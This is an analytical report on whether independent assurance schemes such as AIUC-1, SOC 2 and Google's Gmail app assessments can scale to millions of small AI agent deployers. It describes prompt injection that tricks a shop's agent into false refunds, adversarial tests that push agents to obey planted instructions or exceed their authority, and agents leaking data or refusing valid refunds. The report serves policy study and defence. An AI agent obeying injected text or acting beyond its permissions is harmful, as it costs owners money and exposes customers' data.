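# Can Third-Party Assurance Cover Millions of Small AI Agent Deployers?

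## Small agent deployers and what it takes to check them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. During 2026 hobbyists and small businesses began to run agents in large numbers, mostly without an independent check of how they had set them up. Third-party assurance is a check by someone independent of both the person who runs the agent and the people who rely on it, with a result that others can use. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have long relied on assurance, but it is unclear whether it can extend to millions of people who each run one agent.

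The owner of an online lamp shop with one employee might connect an agent to the shop's mailbox and payment account and tell it to answer customers, look up orders and refund anything under £50 that arrives broken. A stranger can then send a message that the model mistakes for an instruction from the owner (a trick known as prompt injection), and the agent may refund a lamp that nobody bought. It may also paste one customer's address into a reply to another, or misread the returns policy and refuse customers valid refunds. The owner bears the loss from the false refund, but the other two errors harm customers, who never chose the agent and may not know it exists.

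The owner can rent such an agent from a company that hosts it, or install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral early in 2026, on a computer at home. Meta's Business Agent, which is rented, answers a shop's customers and, according to WhatsApp Business, briefs the owner each morning on the chats missed overnight. O'Reilly describes an OpenClaw agent that checks email at six every morning, drafts a reply before its user wakes up and can also send it. One large company controls most of the rented agent's software, while an owner who runs OpenClaw controls all of the software and is responsible for it.

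Either way, the owner is the deployer, meaning the person or firm that sets up an agent and puts it to use, not the developer of its model. EU law uses the same word but excludes purely personal use. The long tail is the many deployers who each run one or a few agents with little money or staff.

### How many there are

The published figures all count slightly different things. The closest to a count of small firms comes from Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), where Mark Zuckerberg said more than 1 million businesses use its Business Agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Some of those businesses are large, such as the Brazilian car rental company Meta cited on the call, which has nearly 400 locations and uses its agent to handle bookings from choice of car to payment.

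The number of deployers is much higher if private individuals are included. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, by October, about two months after its launch, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). An unknown share of those accounts may be idle.

For agents that people install themselves, the best figure is a count of installations. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, cites live checks from late March 2026 that found roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. The number of deployers could be lower, because one person can run several installations. It could also be higher, because OpenClaw's designers meant it to run privately on the user's own device, and the checks would miss correctly configured copies.

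Other figures are less useful for estimating the number of small deployers. The trade publication Cloud Wars reported that Microsoft's customers built 3 million agents with two of its tools in one fiscal year, but that figure counts agents, many of them presumably built inside big companies. Moltbook, a social network for agents, grew to over 1.5 million agent accounts, but that total doesn't show how many owners the agents have.

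Published add-ons are a separate population. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used snapshots of ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, and counted 33,399 listings in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. They warn against reading these counts as numbers of users. But for anyone who wants to check the skills, each listing is a separate item to check. In the June snapshot, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

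These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. A cautious reading is that more than a million businesses and more than ten million individuals had set up some kind of agent by late 2026, with a much smaller and more exposed group running the software on their own machines.

### Kinds of check

Checks differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, a shop owner examines the shop's own agent. In a second-party check, the examiner is someone who will rely on the agent, such as a wholesaler who checks how it behaves before accepting its orders. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the shop owner nor someone who will rely on the agent.

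Definitions of "third-party" vary. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of assurance practitioners, classifies any assessor with a contract with the audited organisation as second-party and reserves "third-party" for reviewers without one. Under that definition, an auditor hired by a shop owner is second-party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This looser definition suits small deployers better, because a shop that wants a certificate will normally have to pay somebody for it. But the stricter definition addresses a real concern, that auditors who depend on fees from the organisations they audit have a reason to be lenient.

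Checks also differ in method:

- An audit compares a system, or the organisation around it, with stated criteria and reports what it finds. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for examining results after the fact, and use "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system and that goes on throughout its life. Many writers treat the two words as synonyms.
- Certification ends in a pass or a fail. A certifier declares that a product or firm met a standard on a certain date, as with the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. (Groves and colleagues use the word for qualifying the auditors themselves. Accreditation, in their glossary, is an official body's check on the organisation that does the checking.)
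- Self-assessment is the deployer's own statement that it meets a set of requirements. The UK government's AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* describes, is one that small firms can use.
- Platform review is a check that a store, marketplace or host makes before or after it lets something reach users.
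- An automated check is a test that software runs without a person judging each item. A scanner that reads every new skill for signs of malice is the obvious case.

Platform review falls between second-party and third-party assurance, because the platform neither writes nor runs the skill but benefits from having more skills in its catalogue. An automated check can't be classified this way until we know who wrote the test and who sees the result.

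### What the checker has to look at

An examiner who visits the lamp shop has at least five things to examine, and different people control them.

The first thing to check is the model. The shop owner did not make it, cannot inspect it and may not notice when the provider replaces it with a newer one.

The model runs inside ordinary software that stores its memory, starts it on schedule and passes its commands along. This software has the same kinds of security flaws as other software. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one that testing the model would not have found, in which OpenClaw accepted a connection address from a web link and connected to it without asking. An attacker who obtained the access token that way could take full control of the installation and run code on the owner's computer.

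A checker also needs to know the agent's tools and permissions, including which mailbox and payment account it can use, its refund limit, and which skills it has. Xiong and Zhang point out that a skill's abilities depend on the machine that hosts it, so the same text can be harmless on one computer and carry wide powers on another. This complicates any scheme for checking skills centrally. They found signs of privileged abilities, such as access to files, networks or passwords, in 85.06% of the skills they could read. That figure measures what the text mentions, not harm, but it means a marketplace's approval of a skill doesn't settle whether a particular shop should have installed it.

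The fourth thing to check is the deployer's instructions, which can fail even when the owner wrote them well. In February 2026, Willison (2026) reposted a complaint from Summer Yue about an agent that had condensed its long record of past work to save space. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. An auditor who read the instructions the day before would have found nothing wrong with them.

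The last thing to check is the deployer's own conduct: whether the owner installs updates, reads the log of refunds, and keeps the agent off the open internet. *ASTELD* traces OpenClaw's exposure on the internet to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and, in some cases, the user's explicit choice. More than 15,000 of the installations in those March checks could be taken over directly by known methods.

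A result applies only to the combination of model, skills and settings that the examiner saw. If the deployer changes the model, adds a skill or raises the refund limit to £500, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that a conclusion that was accurate on the day can mislead "within days or weeks". It recommends attaching explicit assumptions to each finding and letting the finding lapse automatically when an assumption fails. It also recommends deep periodic reviews for slow-moving matters, fresh reviews after big changes, and continuous automated monitoring for the rest.

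They had leading AI companies in mind, though, and unlike the lamp shop, those companies have staff who know when something has changed. Changes are hard to follow even for those who try. By Xiong and Zhang's count, OpenClaw's programmers recorded 16,832 changes to its code in May 2026, more than 500 a day. Most will have been trivial, but many users will have updated late or never, which increases the number of versions an examiner might meet.

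### The arithmetic of human audits

A simple formula gives the number of people it would take to have a human examine every agent once a year:

auditors needed = agents × hours per audit ÷ working hours per auditor per year

Suppose there are 1 million agents, about the number of businesses on Meta's service, and each is audited once a year. If an audit takes 40 hours and an auditor works 1,600 hours a year, this would require 1,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,600 = 25,000 full-time auditors. The 40 hours is an assumption. One audit a year may not be enough because of the staleness problem, and quarterly audits would require 100,000 auditors.

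The best count of the existing workforce comes from the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance goods and services and employed about 12,572 people. That is about half of 25,000, and even this overstates the available supply. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, while 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were companies that used AI and did the work in-house. Much of what they sold was advice, training and software tools. If all 12,572 people worked only on checking agents, they could spend about 20 hours a year on each of a million agents.

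Independent auditors are only a fraction of that total, and DSIT has not said what fraction. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government's plan for developing the industry, calls third-party firms "a relatively small portion" of the market. In June 2026 the trade association techUK still put the workforce at over 12,000, which looks like the old estimate carried forward. It also reported a shortage of people with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical skills, and said there was no agreed standard of competence and no professional body. According to techUK's *One year on*, a government fund for innovation in AI assurance is opening for applications.

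The assurance trade may well grow. DSIT valued it at £1.01 billion in 2024, and the forecasts for 2035 in its two documents are £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. The higher forecast applies only if barriers to AI adoption come down. But wider adoption also means more agents to check. Muse grew from zero to 10 million accounts in about two months, faster than anyone trains auditors.

Forty hours is arguably far too long for a lamp shop. The procedure that Kim and colleagues designed has the assessor interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects, and in a shop several of these are the same person. At four hours each, auditing a million agents would take 2,500 auditors, which is feasible. But it is unclear whether a four-hour audit would find anything, and Kim and colleagues' evidence covers only two systems, one at a large company and one at a public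 agency, plus six interviews with experts.

The working year is more or less fixed, so the remaining options are to reduce the hours spent on each item or the number of separate items. Automated checks reduce the hours. Where many deployers share the same parts, examining those parts once reduces the number of items. For example, an examination of the software behind Meta's service would provide some information about a million shops at once, but it wouldn't cover the refund limit each shop chose.

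### Where the law points

Current US laws and proposals on independent assessment mainly concern the companies that make AI models and systems, rather than small agent deployers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal bills, executive actions and ideas from industry, and a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, sorts them by type. Some would set up private organisations to certify models against specific claims. Others would create a single testing body, have a government office approve systems before release, or place outside assessors within AI companies. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues deliberately focuses on developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

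There is a sensible case for starting with the model developers. A handful of them supply the models that everyone else uses, a few dozen auditors could visit them all, and a fault in a popular model reaches every shop that runs it. But such an audit covers only one of the five things in the lamp shop, and perhaps part of a second if the developer also hosts the agent. It leaves out the permissions the owner granted, the skills the owner added, the instructions, and the owner's habits. It could also miss groups that publish agent software but don't train their own models.

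The remaining type of proposal, audits of particular uses of AI, does apply to deployers. New York City's law on hiring tools is the best-known example. The law covers a named use, but a shop's agent is hard to assign to a single use because it may answer a complaint, send a refund and reorder stock on the same morning.

### Yardsticks

Schemes as different as a card payment rule and an app store can be compared on several measures. One is the money and deployer time spent per item. Another is coverage, the share of all deployers or items that a scheme reaches. A third is the detection rate, the share of faulty or malicious items that a check catches.

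Coverage and detection multiply. A careful audit that catches 90% of faults but reaches 1% of deployers finds 0.9% of all the faults there are. A crude scanner that catches 40% and runs on everything finds 40%. (This assumes that faults are as common among the checked as among the unchecked. With voluntary schemes that is doubtful, since careful people tend to sign up first.)

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. If 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 60 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, and someone has to review all 555 to tell them apart.

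The fourth measure is who pays, which could be the deployer, the platform, the model's developer, an insurer or the taxpayer. This affects coverage, because a fee that is trivial for a software company can exceed what the lamp shop earns from its agent in a year. It also affects auditors' honesty, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they audit.

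## The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

A company that wants an independent check of its AI agent can already buy one. The best-known is based on AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched in 2025. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, contributed to it. A firm that passes receives a certificate, an audit report and a badge for its website, and can insure the agent. Most published accounts of AIUC-1 come from companies that hold the certificate or sell part of the process, so they are good evidence of how the process works but weaker evidence of the certificate's value.

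The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which covers misuse for cyber attacks and weapons. AIUC revises it every quarter, so the next revision after the 15 July 2026 release was due in October. The July release has 51 requirements in force. It accompanied AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Each requirement has controls, the specific measures a firm can take to meet it. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory.

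Some of the requirements suit the lamp shop well. AIUC's filing works through a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The firm would show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records every use of a tool. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

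Other requirements are written for a company with departments. The firm must write separate plans for security breaches, for harmful outputs and for false statements that cost customers money. It must name a person accountable for each kind of system change, review its internal processes regularly, and vet the companies that supply its models. In a shop with one employee, the owner would be accountable for every change and would also review their own work.

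### From scoping to retest

The process begins with scoping, when the company and its assessors decide which agent to examine and with which tools and data. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's safeguards and paperwork and help the company close them.

The next step is collecting evidence. According to Sensiba, another accredited auditor, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. This goes further than a questionnaire, but it assumes that the firm has production code to show. An owner who rents an agent usually has only a settings page.

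AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself, sending the agent thousands of prompts meant to make it invent facts, leak data, obey a planted instruction or misuse a tool. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, went through two rounds of testing and several thousand scenarios. The tests covered Cursor's desktop editor and its cloud agents in "a representative enterprise configuration". A customer who loosens the rules or switches off the review of risky commands may therefore be running a set-up that AIUC never tested.

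The firm fixes the weaknesses that the tests expose, and the auditor writes the final report. The report is about 100 pages long, according to the notes for the Zeno.FM podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which features an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman auditor. Only AIUC can issue the certificate, which it does after reviewing the material.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer service agent, reports two estimates of how long certification takes. AIUC's certification page gives four to eight weeks, and its list of common questions gives five to ten. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. A full audit follows each year.

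With quarterly tests, results can be out of date for only about three months at a time. In its filing, AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent sooner if its model, instructions, tools or authority over payments change. Between retests, though, AIUC-1 relies mainly on first-party checks, in which the firm itself tests and approves important changes.

### Who holds it

Public announcements identify at least nine holders. The image-generation company Recraft announced its certificate in December 2025 (Recraft, 2025). ElevenLabs, Cursor and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it also hold one. The accounting firm KPMG had one of its own AI systems certified and names Fin, Lovable and the legal AI company Harvey as other holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting software company, joined them on 18 November 2026. The total is unclear,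 as KPMG refers only to "a growing group".

None of the nine is a small deployer. Most sell the agent they had certified, and for them the certificate is partly a sales tool. Corporate buyers send long security questionnaires, and the audit report replaces about 70% of that correspondence, according to the podcast's notes. The lamp shop would not get this benefit because its customers don't send questionnaires.

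Immobiliare.it comes closest to a deployer in the sense used here, because it uses a voice agent built on ElevenLabs's platform to answer questions about properties. Although it is Italy's largest property site, its case is the best evidence that certification can take less time and work. Limebear says that companies on the platform start with up to 75% of the 51 requirements already met, which would leave about 13. Immobiliare.it finished in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. These are a vendor's figures, and the two hours don't include writing policies or dealing with the auditor.

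### What it would cost the lamp shop

AIUC does not appear to publish a price, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. The best available guide to how much time an auditor needs is the audit for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The main stage of that audit takes three to nine days, sometimes longer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* explains that an ISO 42001 auditor examines the management system, while AIUC-1 also requires technical tests of the product.

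The estimate below uses that range and assumes that auditors and testers cost £1,000 a day and a day of the owner's time is worth £200. The numbers of testing days and owner's days are guesses.

| First-year cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 3 days: £3,000 | 9 days: £9,000 |
| Four rounds of tests | 1 day each: £4,000 | 3 days each: £12,000 |
| Owner's time | 1 day a week for 4 weeks: £800 | 2 days a week for 8 weeks: £3,200 |
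| Total | £7,800 | £24,200 |

With a refund limit of £50, the low total equals 156 false refunds a year, or three a week. An owner losing that much would stop the agent from making refunds. The comparison leaves out harm to customers, which the owner has little reason to pay to prevent.

Building on a certified platform would cut the total cost by less than 75%. If it removed three quarters of the audit and of the owner's work, the low total would fall only to £4,950, because somebody would still have to test the shop's own agent every quarter. Testing is also the part that AI could make much cheaper.

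The low case also requires seven days (56 hours) of professional time per agent. Certifying a million agents would take 35,000 full-time auditors and testers, nearly three times the UK's AI assurance workforce.

### Lovable and the software its customers build

If the shop cannot afford a certificate, the company that supplies its tools may be able to. Lovable, whose service lets people build apps by chatting with an AI, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 22 July 2026. One certificate at a company like this could in principle benefit many small firms.

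The certificate covers Lovable's own coding agent. Lovable (2026) lists the subjects it addresses, including the handling of passwords and other secrets, secure defaults in generated code, isolated execution and human oversight. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, adds that the assessment covered 75 risks and that Lovable will be retested every quarter. AIUC-1 calls for safeguards against known vulnerabilities in generated code, so a customer's app built on Lovable probably starts with fewer of them.

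A provider's AIUC-1 certificate does not cover the apps its customers build. Suppose the lamp shop's owner uses Lovable to build an assistant that looks up orders. The owner decides which customer records the assistant can read, who may log in and what it may change, and no AIUC tester examines those choices. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It asked banks to make a second check of their own, but a shop has nobody to make one.

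Customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent, according to The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*. Whether a leak from a customer's finished app is covered depends on the wording of the policy.

Fin advises buyers to ask for the full report, since the badge alone doesn't show which product the auditor examined. That is sensible advice for a corporate security team, but someone buying a lamp is unlikely to ask for a 100-page report and may well assume a supplier's badge covers the whole shop.

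### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme. He cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it might lose both a certificate fee and an insurance customer. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

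Another weakness is that the audited firm chooses its own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The audited firm also has a large say in what the auditor examines because, according to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". (In its July filing, AIUC did propose a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.) Under the strict definition that Groves and colleagues use, none of this would count as third-party assurance, because the client pays its auditor.

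As Schellman describes the process, AIUC's staff help the client close gaps, and AIUC then tests the result. AIUC is therefore partly judging its own advice. Accredited auditors provide a second check, but they need AIUC's accreditation to do so. For ISO 42001, by contrast, outside bodies accredit the certifiers.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason not to certify dangerous agents, because it loses money if an agent it certified causes a loss. The podcast's notes describe this as the tester having "skin in the game". Credit rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated, so the reply rebuts part of the comparison with 2008.

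The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. The newsletter article *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes a "carrier-backed policy", meaning one backed by an established insurer. If that insurer pays most of the claims, AIUC loses less immediately, although a run of bad claims could lead the insurer to withdraw its support. AIUC also collects its fees well before most claims would arrive, and having raised $40 million from investors (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*), it is under pressure to grow.

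The incentive also depends on the size of the claims. It should be strongest for an agent that could do millions of dollars of damage to a corporate client. When the lamp shop's agent wrongly refuses a £20 refund, the customer will rarely make a claim, so even an insurer that paid every claim in full would have little reason to test for that fault.

AIUC discloses in its filing that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This risk would be particularly serious with small deployers, because thousands of them might depend on one certified platform.

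### The accountants' offering

AIUC has since gained a partner with more standing, the AICPA, which is the professional body for US accountants. AIUC announced their joint certification on 19 October 2026, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

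SOC 2 is an older report on how a service company, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor, protects its customers' data. A certified public accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion. In a Type II report, the opinion also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. AIUC-1 supplies tests for prompt injection and unauthorised refunds, which SOC 2 lacks. In return, the AICPA brings AIUC an established profession with its own rules on independence.

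For a small deployer, though, the combination means paying for two examinations when one was already too expensive. The AICPA is also revising SOC 2 and will take comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

### What happened when SOC 2 became cheap

To reach small firms, AIUC-1 would need to go through the same change that SOC 2 already has. Corporate customers would not buy from start-ups without a SOC 2 report, and software companies began selling tools that gathered the evidence automatically. Prices then fell. Vanta, one of these companies, sells an express package for around $5,000, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A small software firm can afford a SOC 2 report at that price, though it is still a lot for a shop.

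In April 2026, the accounting profession's own Journal of Accountancy released a podcast episode with an AICPA vice-president, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The episode credits technology vendors with some efficiency gains but warns that promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised concerns about credibility.

A month earlier, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had made much more serious allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, DeepDelver claimed to work for one of the company's clients. The evidence came from a public Google spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found that 493 used identical templates, and that auditors' conclusions were in place before clients had submitted any evidence.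 DeepDelver also alleged that reports marked controls as effective when evidence for them was missing.

Delve denies the claims. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says it doesn't issue compliance reports and independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

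The template figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because honest reports on similar companies would also share a lot of standard wording. A conclusion written before the evidence arrived would be much harder to explain. If Delve is right that the auditors are responsible, that would clear Delve, but the reports would still be in doubt.

The prices also raise doubts. Captain Compliance says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report, certification to the security standard ISO 27001 and work on US health-privacy rules. At the day rate of roughly $1,300 assumed above, $6,000 would buy less than five days of an auditor's time for the whole package, even if none of the money went to software. A low price doesn't prove that an audit is empty, because software can collect evidence much faster than people can, but it leaves little time for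 anyone to question that evidence.

The firms paying for the reports also had little reason to object. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that the firm that buys a report isn't always the one that suffers if the report is wrong. A start-up may need the report only to close a sale, in which case the cheapest auditor who will sign it is the best value. The same would be true of a lamp shop that had to show a certificate to keep its payment account.

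AIUC argues that this can't happen to its certificate. "You can't commoditize it," according to the notes for its podcast appearance, because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or fails them. The argument has some merit, since a firm can't pass a live test by copying a template, as it might with a policy document. But the tests cover only part of the standard. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society. Those documents would be as easy to fill in from a template as anything in SOC 2. The test results also depend on the prompts AIUC selects, the pass mark it sets and the configuration its client submits.

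## Google's security assessments for apps that read Gmail

AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a firm that finds it too expensive can go without. Since 2019, Google has required the developers of many apps that read Gmail to buy an outside security assessment every year or lose access to their users' mail. The minimum price has since fallen by about 95%, from $15,000 to $675, which makes the rule a natural experiment in how a compulsory audit affects small developers. The results are hard to interpret because the assessment changed along with its price, there seems to be no count of the apps that left, and most of the evidence comes from developers who were unhappy enough to write about it.

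### Restricted scopes

An app that wants to read someone's Gmail sends them to a Google page that lists the permissions it wants. If they agree, Google issues the app a token, a digital key to the parts of the account they chose to share, so the app doesn't normally need their password. This system is called OAuth, and each permission is called a scope. A token can last a long time because most providers withdraw it only after the app has gone six months without using it (Li, Tian and Jin, *OAuthHub*, 2026).

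Google ranks the permissions an app can request, called scopes, by how much they expose. Permission to send mail on a user's behalf is "sensitive", while permission to read or change mail or to access Google Drive files broadly is "restricted". According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, an app that can access restricted data from or through a server needs an assessment by an approved outside firm at least every 12 months. Google's staff also review the app and ask for a video showing how it uses each permission.

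The rule followed a July 2018 Wall Street Journal report that developers of Gmail apps, including the email analytics company Return Path, had access to the contents of users' messages. Three months later, Google announced in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* (Wen, 2018) that only certain types of app could have access. These apps could not sell the data or use it for market research, and they had to request the narrowest scope that would do the job. They also had to pass an assessment that included attempts to break into the app and its network, a check that the app deleted closed accounts, and a review of the developer's security policies and plans for handling a breach.

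According to The Register article *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes*, the assessment would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more a year. Developers could choose between two approved firms, Leviathan Security and Bishop Fox. Existing apps had until 15 February 2019 to apply for Google's review and until the end of that year to complete the assessment.

### Who paid, who left and who redesigned

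GMass, an email marketing tool with essentially one developer, paid for a security assessment. GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* describes eight months of correspondence, videos and forms. The assessor, Leviathan, quoted for three days of work. It began testing on 26 August 2019 and found a critical flaw the same day, an SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to an app's database. The developer fixed it that evening and received the letter of assessment in October.

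The same developer had two other Gmail apps that earned nothing, and decided not to pay for security assessments for either. One of them, Wordzen, had 25 active users. In an earlier post, GMass named two other small services, Context.io and EmailMonkey, that had already announced they would close.

Several developers changed their products to avoid the assessment. IFTTT, which lets an event in one app trigger an action in another, says it removed every Gmail trigger on 31 March 2019 and kept only the actions that send mail. HotHardware's *Gmail IFTTT Integration Will Soon Be Gutted* quotes the company blaming the "massive refactoring" that full access would have required. Romain Vialard reported in a developers' forum thread, *Gmail Security Assessment* (2019), that removing an app's permission to contact outside servers was enough to avoid the assessment, although Google took nearly two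 months to confirm this.

Changes like these probably made users safer, because an app can't leak mail from an outside server if it can't send mail there. But developers could also avoid the assessment without making users safer. One reader of the GMass post planned to rebuild an extension to copy the data straight from the open Gmail page. The extension would then fall outside Google's rule but still have access to much the same information.

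Leave Me Alone, which unsubscribes people from newsletters, first expected to close. James Ivings, a co-founder of the company behind it, told The Register that the charges were "well beyond our means". Leave Me Alone says it then changed how the app handled Gmail, keeping login details only while a user was logged in. Its security page now displays a certificate from a Google-approved assessor. Clean Email, a rival, had predicted in a comment to TechSpot that the market for independent Gmail apps would "simply die". That prediction was too pessimistic, although developers who survived are easier to find years later than those who closed.

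### How the assessment became cheaper

By 2022 Google had moved to a common standard, the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA). The App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google founded, maintains it. CASA draws its requirements from a public checklist for web applications, so each laboratory tests for the same things and can automate much of the work. Google (2022) described self-assessment or an automated scan for low-risk apps, and laboratory work for apps with many users, very sensitive data or a recent breach. Developers with other security certificates could skip some checks.

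In March 2023 the App Defense Alliance cut the number of requirements from 134 to 73, according to its *Update 03-29-2023* (2023). Most of the deleted requirements duplicated others. NCC Group became the third assessor in October 2019, and by May 2026 the Alliance had eight authorised laboratories, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). Some of the eight may test only mobile apps.

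For a while, many developers paid nothing for these assessments. They scanned their own apps and answered questions on a portal run by the accounting firm PwC, whose staff checked the answers. Google ended this in May 2024 and told developers they would now bear "a small cost". The thread *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024) reproduces the notice, and in it Vialard guessed that Google had been paying PwC. Under the new arrangement, developers paid $540 a year, a rate Google had negotiated with one laboratory, TAC Security.

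It is hard to tell how much automation and competition each contributed to the fall in price. GMass did not disclose what it paid, but if it paid the advertised minimum for three days' work, Leviathan charged $5,000 a day. That is almost four times the roughly $1,300 a day assumed for AIUC-1, which suggests that having only two approved firms kept prices up. Even at the lower rate, $675 buys about half a day of an expert's time, so most of the assessment must now be automated.

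### Who does what at each level

CASA has three assurance levels, which replaced an older system of tiers. All levels have the same requirements and differ only in how compliance is checked, according to the App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels*.

At AL0 the developer checks the app without a laboratory. *Google CASA 2026* (Khalil, 2025) says that this level doesn't lead to formal certification and that Google assigns apps only to the two levels above it.

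According to PalindromeLabs' *ASA-WG*, a copy of the Alliance's working documents, the developer runs the tests at AL1 and sends the results to a laboratory, which judges whether the evidence is complete and sufficient. The Alliance's page on levels instead describes AL1 as "Lab Tested". Practice may vary, since some laboratories run the scan themselves.

At AL2, the laboratory directly tests the running app and the systems that host it and store its data. Under the equivalent older tier, assessors needed read-only access to the developer's cloud account or had to watch the developer enter commands on a shared screen.

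Google assigns each app's level based on how sensitive the data is, how many users the app has and Google's own risk indicators. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, an app that reaches the top tier stays there in later years. Because Google assigns the level, the scheme avoids one weakness of AIUC-1, where the client has a large say in what the auditor examines, but the developer still chooses and pays the laboratory.

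In November 2026 TAC Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment* listed AL1 at $675, or $855 with unlimited retests, and AL2 at $5,400. A $4,500 package covers unlimited AL1 assessments. Other laboratories give prices only on request, so these figures may not represent the whole market. TAC also advertises a "100% success rate". This does not necessarily mean its testing is lax, because developers can fix what the laboratory finds and try again. In 2019 Leviathan told GMass that nobody had failed its assessments either. But users can learn little about which apps are safer from a test that everyone eventually passes. TAC includes a SOC 2 audit with its AL2 assessment at no extra charge, but this does not resolve the doubts about cheap SOC 2 reports.

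### What the fee does to a small app

An app with 200 users who each pay $5 a month has annual revenue of $12,000. The table shows how much of that revenue each fee would take, and how many users an app would need at the same price for the fee to be at most a tenth of its revenue.

| Annual fee | Share of $12,000 revenue | Users needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (2019 minimum) | 125% | 2,500 |
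| $5,400 (AL2) | 45% | 900 |
| $675 (AL1) | 5.6% | 113 |

At the 2019 price, the developer would have closed or redesigned this app. The $675 fee is an ordinary business cost, although the developer also has to spend time on forms and repairs. Promotion to AL2 would seriously hurt the business, and the developer doesn't control when it happens.

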